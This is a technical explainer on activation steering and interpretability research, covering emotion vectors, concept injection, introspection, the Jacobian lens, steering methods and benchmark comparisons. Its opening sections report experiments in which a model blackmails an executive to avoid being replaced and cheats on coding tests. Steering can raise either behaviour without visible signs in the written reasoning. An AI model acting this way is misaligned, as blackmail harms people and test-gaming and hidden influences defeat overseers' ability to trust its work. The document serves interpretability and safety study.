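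Removal can also break the network. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to remove a "decision direction" from all 48 layers of a model that chose blackmail in 67% of baseline runs. The rate fell to 0%, but all fifteen outputs were gibberish. Removing a random direction also broke the model in three of five attempts. A random direction usually accounts for a tiny share of an activation, so the removal procedure itself probably caused much of the damage. A useful test therefore needs a control direction and a separate measure of whether the outputs still make sense.

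### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The LessWrong post followed a larger study of a similar question, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Anthropic's researchers compiled 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and used its activations to derive a vector for each emotion.

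The researchers first checked that the vectors track more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user writes that they have taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. The researchers changed only the dose. As it rose to life-threatening levels, the reading just before the model's reply increased along the "afraid" vector and fell along the "calm" vector.

The best-known result comes from a test in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that the company is about to replace Alex with another AI system, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The reading along the "desperate" vector rose while the model processed the executive's desperate emails. It rose again when the model wrote about how little time it had and decided to blackmail the executive, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

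The readings could reflect the drama of the scene without influencing the decision, so the researchers also steered the model. Without steering, it chose blackmail in 22% of runs across similar scenarios. Amplifying the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and amplifying the "calm" vector lowered it. These opposite effects are evidence against the idea that any disturbance to the activations makes blackmail more likely. The 22% rate is for an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic describes the behaviour as rare in the released version.

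The researchers found the same pattern on programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The reading along "desperate" rose with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Amplifying "desperate" or suppressing "calm" made such cheating more common, and amplifying "calm" made it rarer. When the researchers suppressed "calm", the text contained outbursts in capital letters. Amplifying "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed, so a person who read only the text would have missed the influence.

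The effects were not always proportional to the strength of steering. Moderately amplifying "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. An experimenter who tried only one strength would be misled about what the vector does.

It is less clear how much the word "desperate" explains. The vector comes from stories, where desperate characters often take drastic or dishonest steps. It may therefore represent some drastic behaviour as well as the feeling, which could account for some of the blackmail. The dose experiment shows that emotion vectors respond to situations as well as words, but it doesn't separate the emotion from the behaviour that usually goes with it in fiction.

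*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes the term "functional emotions", which Anthropic uses for these patterns. In animals and people, an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas the vectors change the output without this wider reorganisation. Claude also has a consistent, separate pattern for each emotion, which fits poorly with evidence that the neural signatures of human emotions vary. Neither objection affects the steering results. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything, and it says the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text, including a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood.

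### Asking a model whether it notices an injected concept

In the emotion study, the researchers knew which vector they had added and observed the model's behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether the model itself could report the addition. Lindsey calls adding the vector "concept injection".

For each of 50 random words, he prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the word and recorded the activation just before its response. He then subtracted the average activation for other words to get a vector for each word. Next, he told the model that experimenters might inject a "thought" into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added a vector while it processed the question and answered. A response counted as a success if it was coherent and the model claimed to detect a thought, then named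 the right concept. The claim had to come before any mention of the concept because steering often makes a model mention a concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. With nothing injected, it claimed a detection in none of 100 trials, though its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the nine released models in the study, all of which predate today's leading models.

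The model often failed to detect weak injections. Sometimes it denied detecting anything, but the concept still influenced its answer. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting anything and then mentioned the calm ocean. At high strengths, it rambled about the concept or produced garbled text. When Lindsey injected the vector at later layers, the model sometimes detected the concept only after writing the word.

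Several controls test simpler explanations for the model's reported detections. Injecting the vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not increase the number of affirmative answers, which suggests that the vectors don't just make the model more likely to answer "yes". To test whether the model claims a detection because that lets it talk about the injected word, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice even if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

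The result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and the state must not influence it through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, beyond having a tendency to write the word for it. He says the experiments give only indirect evidence that this last requirement is met.

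Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, offer a more modest reading. They repeated the detection experiment on large open models and found that the models could detect that something was abnormal even when they couldn't reliably identify it. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept. Some of Lindsey's results fit this account. Strong random vectors, which represent no known concept, led Opus 4.1 to claim a detection in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named showed no pattern.

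A simple mechanism that detects unusual activations can't by itself explain the 20%, because those trials required the right word. But it might do so in combination with the ordinary effect of steering, which makes the model more likely to write the injected word. The model could then report correctly without representing "a thought about bread". Whether this counts as introspection depends on how much weight one gives to Lindsey's fourth requirement.

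*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) argues that models' ability to detect injected concepts is more than a shallow trick. In open models, it found moderate detection rates, no false positives across varied prompts, and evidence against a simple link between the vectors and "yes" answers. The ability appeared only after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Removing the directions behind refusals improved detection by 53%, which suggests that ordinary testing understates what these models can do. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters learned to report injected concepts, including some that never appeared in its training. Since developers can train this behaviour, we can infer little from the behaviour alone about how a model acquired it.

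Injection can also make a model's account of itself false. Lindsey forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to write that. It normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the reply, the model more often claimed it had intended the word and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the reply had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depends on its earlier activations, so anyone who can change those activations can make it claim an intention it never had.

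### Concepts a model can put into words

If a model can report some concepts and not others, the reportable ones are salient in a sense that readability, prominence and use don't capture. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study, developed a way to find them, which they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer they compute

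J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

The average runs over token positions and a thousand varied prompts. Multiplying J by the table that converts final activations into word scores gives one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The vector for "spider" is roughly the average gradient of the "spider" score at the current and later positions. It is closely related to TCAV's directional derivative, but it averages over many contexts and counts the size of each effect as well as its sign. Averaging helps find what the model tends to verbalise in general, rather than what a direction does in one sentence.

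At most about 25 of these lens vectors are strongly active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation as a sum of a few of them with positive weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. These sums account for less than 10% of the variation in activations.

The researchers then split ordinary concept vectors into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. In one experiment, the model silently picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The concept vectors for the items came from "Tell me about" prompts, much as in Lindsey's study. The researchers swapped the chosen item's component for another item's and checked whether the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. A second experiment used questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. They built a vector for each middle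 step by averaging the activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracting the average over all the middle steps. They swapped the middle step and checked whether the model's top answer changed to match.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
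| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part contains only about 6–7% of the concept vector's variance in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second, yet it produces most of the effect. If we treat variance as squared length, a 6.5% share means the cosine between that part and the whole vector is about 0.25. Most of a typical concept vector therefore contributes little to whether the model can report the concept.

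The same pattern held when the researchers injected concepts and looked for the injected concept's word at the point where the model names the detected thought. The J-space part produced the right word nearly as often as the lens vectors did, while the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength. This test measures whether the model can name a concept more than whether it notices one, so it doesn't settle the dispute over detection. It also shows that a wrong report can have an internal source. Without any injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", and the lens already showed "elephant" while the model was processing the prompt. A seemingly arbitrary guess may come from a concept that the prompt evoked.

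Swapping lens vectors is also a better causal test than adding a large vector, because it exchanges the two concepts' existing strengths and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer about legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, random swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it computes the number. This is evidence against the possible objection that the swap works because the "spider" vector already contains some "8".

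The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words across sixteen kinds of question. The answer changed to match the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The method worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept was less prominent, as measured above by its cosine with the activation.

Gurnee and colleagues also showed that a model can represent a concept in a form the lens can read without using it for the task at hand. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but unstated, along with tasks such as naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, or continuing the text. The lens showed the language about equally often in every task. When they replaced the model's representation of Spanish with that of French, the model named French as the language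 and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. A lens reading of "Spanish" therefore indicates that the concept is available, but only an intervention on a particular task shows whether the model relies on it for that task.

The study takes its title from global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues claim several of the same functions for the J-space but not the same architecture, and they take no position on subjective experience. A more sceptical reading is that the directions influence words because the researchers selected them for doing so. This selection probably explains part of the advantage in naming items. It explains less of the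 result for hidden steps such as "spider", which the model never writes, and it gives no reason to expect that the same swap would change the named language while leaving the continuation in Spanish. The lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, so it can miss those that need a phrase.

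## How does adding a concept vector amplify a behaviour?

Steering changes a network's activations but leaves its weights alone, so the effect disappears when the intervention stops.

Researchers had been shifting activations along a "smile" direction in image generators since 2016, and others had found steering vectors for language models by gradient descent, which required a new optimisation for every vector. The method took its present form in 2023, when Turner, Thiergart and colleagues replaced the optimisation with a subtraction in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. In their method, activation addition, they ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by a constant and added it to the activations of a new prompt. GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, normally continued "I hate you because"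 with an insult, but with the vector added it continued with a declaration of love.

Two months later, *Representation Engineering* (2023) combined steering with reading in a larger programme that covered honesty, emotion and power-seeking. In a talk on this work, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) compares reading to a brain scan and steering to stimulating the areas the scan picks out. When the researchers asked a model who was president in 2030, it made up an answer. After they increased its honesty, it answered that this was unknown.

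*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., December 2023) replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters. The vector is the average difference in activations at the letter's position. Later work has mostly refined the operation and the choice of layer and strength.

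### Four ways to change an activation

In the formulas below, h is the activation and u is the concept direction at length 1, so h · u is the concept's component. The simplest operation is addition:

h′ = h + αu

The number α is the steering strength. In the earlier example, the activation was (0.6, 3, 4) and the concept direction was (1, 0, 0). Setting α to 2 changes the activation to (2.6, 3, 4) and raises its cosine with the concept direction from about 0.12 to 0.46. The output that counted the concept's component ten times rises from 13 to 33, and the output that ignored the concept stays at 7. A negative α suppresses the concept, but it can overshoot: setting α to −2 leaves a component of −1.4, which is further from zero than the original 0.6.

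Addition takes no account of how much of the concept is already present, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes as a major one. Adding 2 moves a component of 0.6 to 2.6 and a component of 3 to 5, so the strength alone doesn't determine where the activation ends up. Clamping fixes this by setting the component to a chosen value t:

h′ = h + (t − h · u)u

With t = 2.6, both activations end up with a component of 2.6, so clamping raises the first and lowers the second. Researchers also clamp the features of sparse autoencoders, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet. They fix the feature's value inside the autoencoder, then convert the result back into an ordinary activation. Wehner and colleagues note that this takes more computation and degrades the model more, because the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect.

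Projection removes the component:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Removing the component along u is clamping with t = 0, which turns (0.6, 3, 4) into (0, 3, 4). A developer can get a similar effect permanently by editing the weights. If W is the table of weights through which a part of the network writes to the residual stream, replacing W with W − uuᵀW stops that part from writing along u. Both methods assume that a component of zero means the concept is absent. If neutral text has an average component of 0.5, setting it to zero pushes the activation slightly towards the concept's opposite.

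Rotation turns the activation towards the concept and keeps its length. Let r be the length of h, let w be the direction of everything in h except the concept's component, and let γ be the cosine the experimenter wants:

h′ = r(γu + √(1 − γ²) w)

In the example, r is about 5.04 and w is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Rotating to a cosine of 0.46 gives about (2.32, 2.68, 3.57), the same result as adding 2 and then rescaling to the original length. The rotation shrinks the other two components by about 11%, so the output that ignores the concept falls from 7 to about 6.3. A rotation can therefore change behaviour unrelated to the concept. *Angular Steering* (2025) and several later methods use rotations. The rationale is that an activation of normal length is less likely to disrupt the network.

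### From the altered layer to the next word

The added vector αu affects the output in two ways. It is carried forward directly by the residual stream, and it changes what the later layers add to that stream. The change in the final activation is therefore αu plus the sum of the changes in the later layers' contributions.

The network then rescales the final activation and multiplies it by a table with one row per token, which gives every token a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

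*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the direct route to predict what a vector will do, multiplying the steering vector by the table of word scores. If the target word gets a high score, adding the vector should make that word more likely. Across three models, this estimate correlated at 0.73 to 0.84 with the measured change in the word's probability.

The indirect route is harder to predict. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied vectors that reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that vectors at different layers worked about equally well. The shift that an early vector produced at each later layer was nearly perpendicular to that layer's own steering vector, so the vectors seem to work through different mechanisms.

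Once the scores have changed, softmax has a less obvious effect. Suppose that each unit of strength raises the score of "wedding" by 2, raises "party" by 1 and leaves "report" unchanged, and that the model starts out strongly preferring "report". The probabilities are:

| Strength | "wedding" | "party" | "report" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
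| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 3% |

As the concept vector's strength increases, "Party" becomes more likely up to a strength of about 2.25 and then less likely, although its score keeps rising. A token's probability rises only while its score grows faster than the average growth rate of all tokens' scores, weighted by their current probabilities. That average increases as the fastest-growing tokens become more likely, so it eventually exceeds the growth rate of every token except the fastest.

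Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that this rise and fall is the general pattern in a simplified model where every concept is a set of tokens. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, so there is a range of strengths where the target tokens are still rising but the model hasn't yet collapsed onto a few of them. The proof assumes that each prompt contains only one concept and that the model has learned its training data perfectly, which no real model does, but the predictions held in tests on eleven language models. The strengths at which tokens peak depend on the prompt, so one strength can't suit every input.

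Transformers rescale activations before each layer, which also limits the effect of a very large strength. Adding 100 to the first number of our example gives the activation a cosine of 0.999 with the concept direction. After rescaling, the next layer receives almost the same input whatever the prompt was, so the model loses nearly all the information it needs to produce a sensible answer.

### Choosing the layer

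Researchers usually choose a layer by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 Chat at every layer with multipliers of −1 and 1 and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions for each behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the effect was strongest around layer 13 of 32 for all seven behaviours. The examples of refusal and non-refusal separated suddenly at layer 10, which may explain why steering works less well at much earlier layers. Adding the vector at a very late layer leaves little computation for it to influence.

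The best layer for steering is not always in the middle of the network. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards weddings, the effect was strongest at layer 6 of 48. Billa found that a late layer worked better for factual completions, such as naming a capital's country. He used the logit lens, which applies the network's final word-scoring step to intermediate activations, and measured how often the top-scoring word was the correct answer. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the top-scoring word was never correct in layers 0 to 15, and accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering worked at layer 22 but had no effect at the middle layer.

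The concepts were already in the middle layers, but not in a form that a difference in means could use. A small nonlinear network could predict the next item in a sequence, such as the day after Wednesday, from layer 5 with 91% accuracy. Billa concludes that difference-in-means steering works only where the concept can be read with the lens. Across 24 matched concepts with two possible answers each, the lens's best accuracy correlated with the strongest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in each of five models. But across his five more varied families of concepts, the correlation was 0.18, indistinguishable from zero.

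Billa's outcome measure also favours late layers, because it is the probability of one specific next word, while a behaviour such as refusal can start with many words. In his test on a small Llama model, the middle layer separated refusals from other responses almost perfectly, and steering worked there. Single-word facts may need a late layer and broad behaviours a middle one, but nobody has tested this on the same models with the same measure of success.

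Testing every layer at every strength takes time, so researchers look for shortcuts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) first tries every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, then tests nine strengths from −2 to 2 at only the nine layers around the best one. It picks the layer with the largest combined gain from steering in both directions, which puts layers that can only amplify the behaviour at a disadvantage. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) skip test runs and score each layer by how widely the differences between paired examples spread out. They warn that steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor to choose a separate layer for each prompt.

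The effect of steering every layer instead of one depends on the model. In *First-Order Steering* (2026), switching from one layer to all of them raised the average rate of the target behaviours from 64.7% to 81.2% on a Qwen model, barely changed it on Gemma and lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% on Mistral. One difficulty is that researchers usually compute each layer's vector from an unsteered run, but in a steered run the earlier vectors have already changed the activations that later layers receive. *Representation Engineering* deals with this by recomputing the vectors one layer at a time, starting from the earliest, which requires extra computation for every input.

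*Selective Steering* (2026) rotates activations only at layers where the average positive and negative activations point in opposite directions (their dot product is negative). This worked much better than steering only the later half of the layers. Steering all layers was surprisingly competitive but less dependable. The comparison used the rotation angle that worked best for the selective method, so it probably overstates that method's advantage.

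### Choosing positions, strength and combinations

The experimenter also chooses which tokens to alter. Turner and colleagues add their vector at the start of the prompt, and Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every position after the user's prompt. *Where to Steer* adds its vector only at the last token. The effect can still reach later tokens, because attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. According to Wehner and colleagues, steering every token can have a stronger effect but does more harm to the model's other abilities.

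Multipliers from different papers are hard to compare because the change to an activation also depends on the vector's length. Turner and colleagues usually tried values from 3 to 20, while Panickssery and colleagues used small multipliers because larger ones made the text worse. But a multiplier of 2 on a long vector can change an activation more than a multiplier of 10 on a short one. Typical activation lengths also differ between layers and models.

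One solution is to express the strength as a share of the activation's usual length. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotions in a speech model, scales each direction to length 1 and multiplies it by the layer's median activation length. At the default strength of 0.30, the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation, although the code gradually reduces it towards the last layers. Before that reduction, an activation of typical length with no component along the concept would have a cosine of about 0.29 with the concept direction after the addition. In our example, adding 2 to an activation of length 5.04 is a push of about 40%.

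To steer several concepts at once, an experimenter can add their vectors together, each with its own strength. If the directions overlap, each vector also changes the other concepts' readings. Suppose a second concept has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose cosine with the first is 0.6. Adding 2 along each direction raises both readings by 3.2, because each vector adds 1.2 to the other concept's reading. Using a strength of 1.25 for each gives the intended rise of 2. This correction works only for linear readings, and later layers may still respond to the combination in unexpected ways. Wehner and colleagues report that adding several vectors tends to degrade the model's output. They also describe steering each concept at a different layer and replacing the overlapping vectors with a perpendicular set.

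### Direction and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the two effects separately. They tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and steered each at a layer three-quarters of the way through the model. They used one dataset on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment.

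They first tested whether the concept information is in an activation's direction or its length. A probe on the full activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified the sentiment of film reviews with 92.5% accuracy. After they scaled every activation to length 1, the probe still scored 92.4%, but a probe given only the length scored 53.4%, close to chance. The other models and datasets showed the same pattern, even Gemma, where activation lengths vary far more, although some of the Gemma probes were weak to begin with. Direction therefore carries nearly all the information about these concepts that the probes can read, which supports the case for rotation.

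The length of the activations affected how much steering damaged the model's predictions. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation to a fixed cosine with the concept vector, then multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. They measured the damage with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia passages as a multiple of its value without steering.

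| Target cosine | Length × 0.9 | Original length | Length × 1.1 | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut the perplexity penalty by a factor of about 1.8. Length had little effect on the concept itself, as scores on the target tasks varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore recommend choosing the angle and the length separately, and increasing the length modestly when the angle is large.

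Their explanation is that when an activation's length is fixed, strengthening one concept weakens everything else in it. In the worked example, rotating (0.6, 3, 4) to a cosine of 0.7 at the original length gives about (3.53, 2.16, 2.88), so the other two components shrink by 28%. Lengthening the result by 20% gives (4.23, 2.59, 3.45), which reduces the loss to 14%. At a cosine of 0.3, the rotation shrinks the other components by only 4%, which is consistent with the finding that length hardly matters there.

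This can't be the whole explanation, because each layer rescales the activation before reading it, so two versions that differ only in length give the next layer the same input. Length matters only when later layers add to the residual stream, because an addition of a given size changes the direction of a longer activation less. A longer activation may help by diluting what those layers add in response to a distorted input.

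When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every token's activation, rescaling the result to its original length made little difference. When they chose the strength for each token so that all tokens reached the same cosine similarity with the vector, restoring the original length was much more harmful at high target cosines. These results are hard to reconcile, but the first token might explain some of the difference. Its activation vector is unusually long in Llama and Qwen models, so a fixed addition barely turns it, whereas a fixed target cosine turns it as far as it turns any other token's.

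The practical advice also matters mostly at strengths too high to be useful. At the original length, the average gain on the target tasks was 6.0 percentage points at a cosine of 0.3, 6.7 at 0.5 and only 3.5 at 0.7. Raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 added less than one point but increased the perplexity ratio from 1.71 to 7.98. Even with the extra length, a model at 0.7 predicts ordinary text so badly that it is close to useless. The longest setting tested, 1.2 times the original length, worked best at 0.5 and 0.7, so the ideal length there may be greater. The study tested one layer per model and only difference-in-means vectors, and Aparin and Gaintseva say it gives no automatic rule for choosing a length on a new model or task.

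## How well does steering work compared with prompting and fine-tuning?

A developer who wants a language model to mention baseball in its answers can prompt or fine-tune it, and both are easier than changing its activations. Prompting puts the request in the model's input. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones.

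### How AxBench compares the methods

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and eight kinds of steering on the same tests. The tests used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with interventions at layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger one. Each of these four settings had its own 500 concepts, taken from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues sparse autoencoder features with automatically generated labels.

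Each concept had 144 training examples. In half, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini responded to an instruction and included the concept in its response, while in the other half Gemma responded normally.

One task was detection, which asks whether a method can tell text that contains the concept from text that doesn't. The other was steering. The model answered ten everyday instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept, and GPT-4o-mini graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: is the concept there, does the answer address the instruction, and is the text fluent? The overall score is the harmonic mean:

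overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model can't score well just by repeating "baseball".

For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. Prompting has no strength to tune. A language model wrote a prompt for the concept, and Gemma received it before the instruction.

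### What AxBench found

The table shows steering scores (0 to 2) for one layer of each model and the average over all four settings. Detection scores are also averages, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering, 2B layer 10 | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, average | Detection, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 | – |
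| Full fine-tuning (2B only, 20 concepts) | 0.637 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labels | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Principal component of pair differences | 0.117 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.712 |
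| Principal component of positive examples | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.912 |

On average, prompting beat every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. The gap was small on the 2B model, where LoReFT and ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at layer 10, but large on the 9B model. Larger models follow instructions better, and none of the steering methods improved nearly as much with size.

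Small differences in this table mean little. Prompting doesn't depend on the layer, yet it scored 0.698 in the layer 10 setting and 0.731 in the layer 20 setting of the same model. The two settings used different concepts, so the choice of concepts alone can probably move a score by a few hundredths.

The linear probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts and almost the worst for steering, the clearest case of a gap between the two. Choosing a sparse autoencoder feature by how well it detects the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Detection was also fairly easy here, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

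The scores near the bottom may be worse than they look, because models score above zero even without steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports unsteered scores of 0.164, 0.159 and 0.169 for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model over 50 concepts, presumably because some answers touch on the concept by chance. Sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.165 in AxBench. The concepts and models differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that steering with those features had almost no useful effect.

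### Better-trained vectors

The last row of the AxBench table is the most misleading. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark with better-trained vectors, and the weakest method in AxBench became one of the strongest.

Training starts with a random steering vector and adjusts it until the model, with the vector added, assigns a high probability to answers that contain the concept. The original method kept the vector's strength at 1 during training. Other researchers improved on this by varying the strength at random during training and searching for the best value afterwards. Bao and colleagues trained the strength together with the direction, which removes the need for a search.

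They had to work out how to do this without one of the two doing all the learning. The change in the product αv over one training step is

(change in α) · v + α · (change in v) + (change in α) · (change in v)

and they wanted all three terms to stay moderate however large the model is. Their analysis implies that if the direction learns faster, the strength must learn proportionally more slowly. It also led them to start the strength at a multiple of the square root of the activation's width. For a model with about 2,000 numbers per activation and the multiple of 8 that worked well on Gemma-2-2B, the strength starts at around 360 instead of 1. That probably explains much of the old version's failure, since its push was tiny.

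Their other change was to steer only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Attention carries the effect to later tokens, so steering this way works more like adding an instruction to the prompt than like adding the vector at every token.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Vector trained at strength 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
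| Strength varied in training, then searched | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Strength trained with the direction | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| The same, on four prompt tokens only | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Four tokens, trained to prefer answers with the concept | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The best vectors beat prompting on the 2B Gemma and 32B Qwen models but did worse than prompting on the 9B Gemma model. The Qwen win was narrow and covered 100 concepts, while the Gemma results cover 500. For the Gemma models, Bao and colleagues reused the prompting scores from the original AxBench paper.

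Steering's wins also depend on short prompts. In the small-scale tests, prompts averaged only 13 to 21 tokens. When Bao and colleagues steered models on maths problems with prompts of around 1,000 tokens, prompting won on all three models. On Qwen, prompting scored 1.47, against 1.08 for the best four-token vector and 0.90 for the best vector applied to every token. On the two Gemma models, the four-token vectors did worse than the vectors applied to every token. The effect of steering only four tokens seems to fade in a long text unless the model is large.

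Trained vectors have also come close to LoRA. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares LoRA with a "shift adapter", a trained offset, on AxBench's 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B. The shift adapter scored 0.867 and LoRA 0.914, a small but statistically reliable difference. LoRA scored only about 0.64 on that model in the original benchmark. The new comparison used shorter answers and chose each method's training rate by its steering score, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. They still suggest that the original benchmark understated how well both fine-tuning and steering work.

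### Sparse autoencoders, second attempt

The AxBench results for sparse autoencoders were disappointing partly because an earlier demonstration had been so vivid. In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of Claude online for 24 hours with its Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified, and the model brought up the bridge whatever people asked.

Experimenters later tried to get the same effect from Llama-3.1-8B with the Eiffel Tower. They found one clear Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of 32 and used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS to score answers with AxBench's three questions. Steering worked best at a strength of about half the length of a typical activation, and the useful range around it was narrow. Weaker steering had no visible effect, and stronger steering produced strings of repeated letters.

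At the best strength, the steered model scored 0.44, while the unsteered model scored 1.67 when its system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) told it to mention the tower in every response. The steered answers averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. An answer with those grades would score about 1.0 overall. The actual average was less than half that because many answers got a zero on at least one of the three. Often they mentioned the tower in broken text, or were fluent but left it out.

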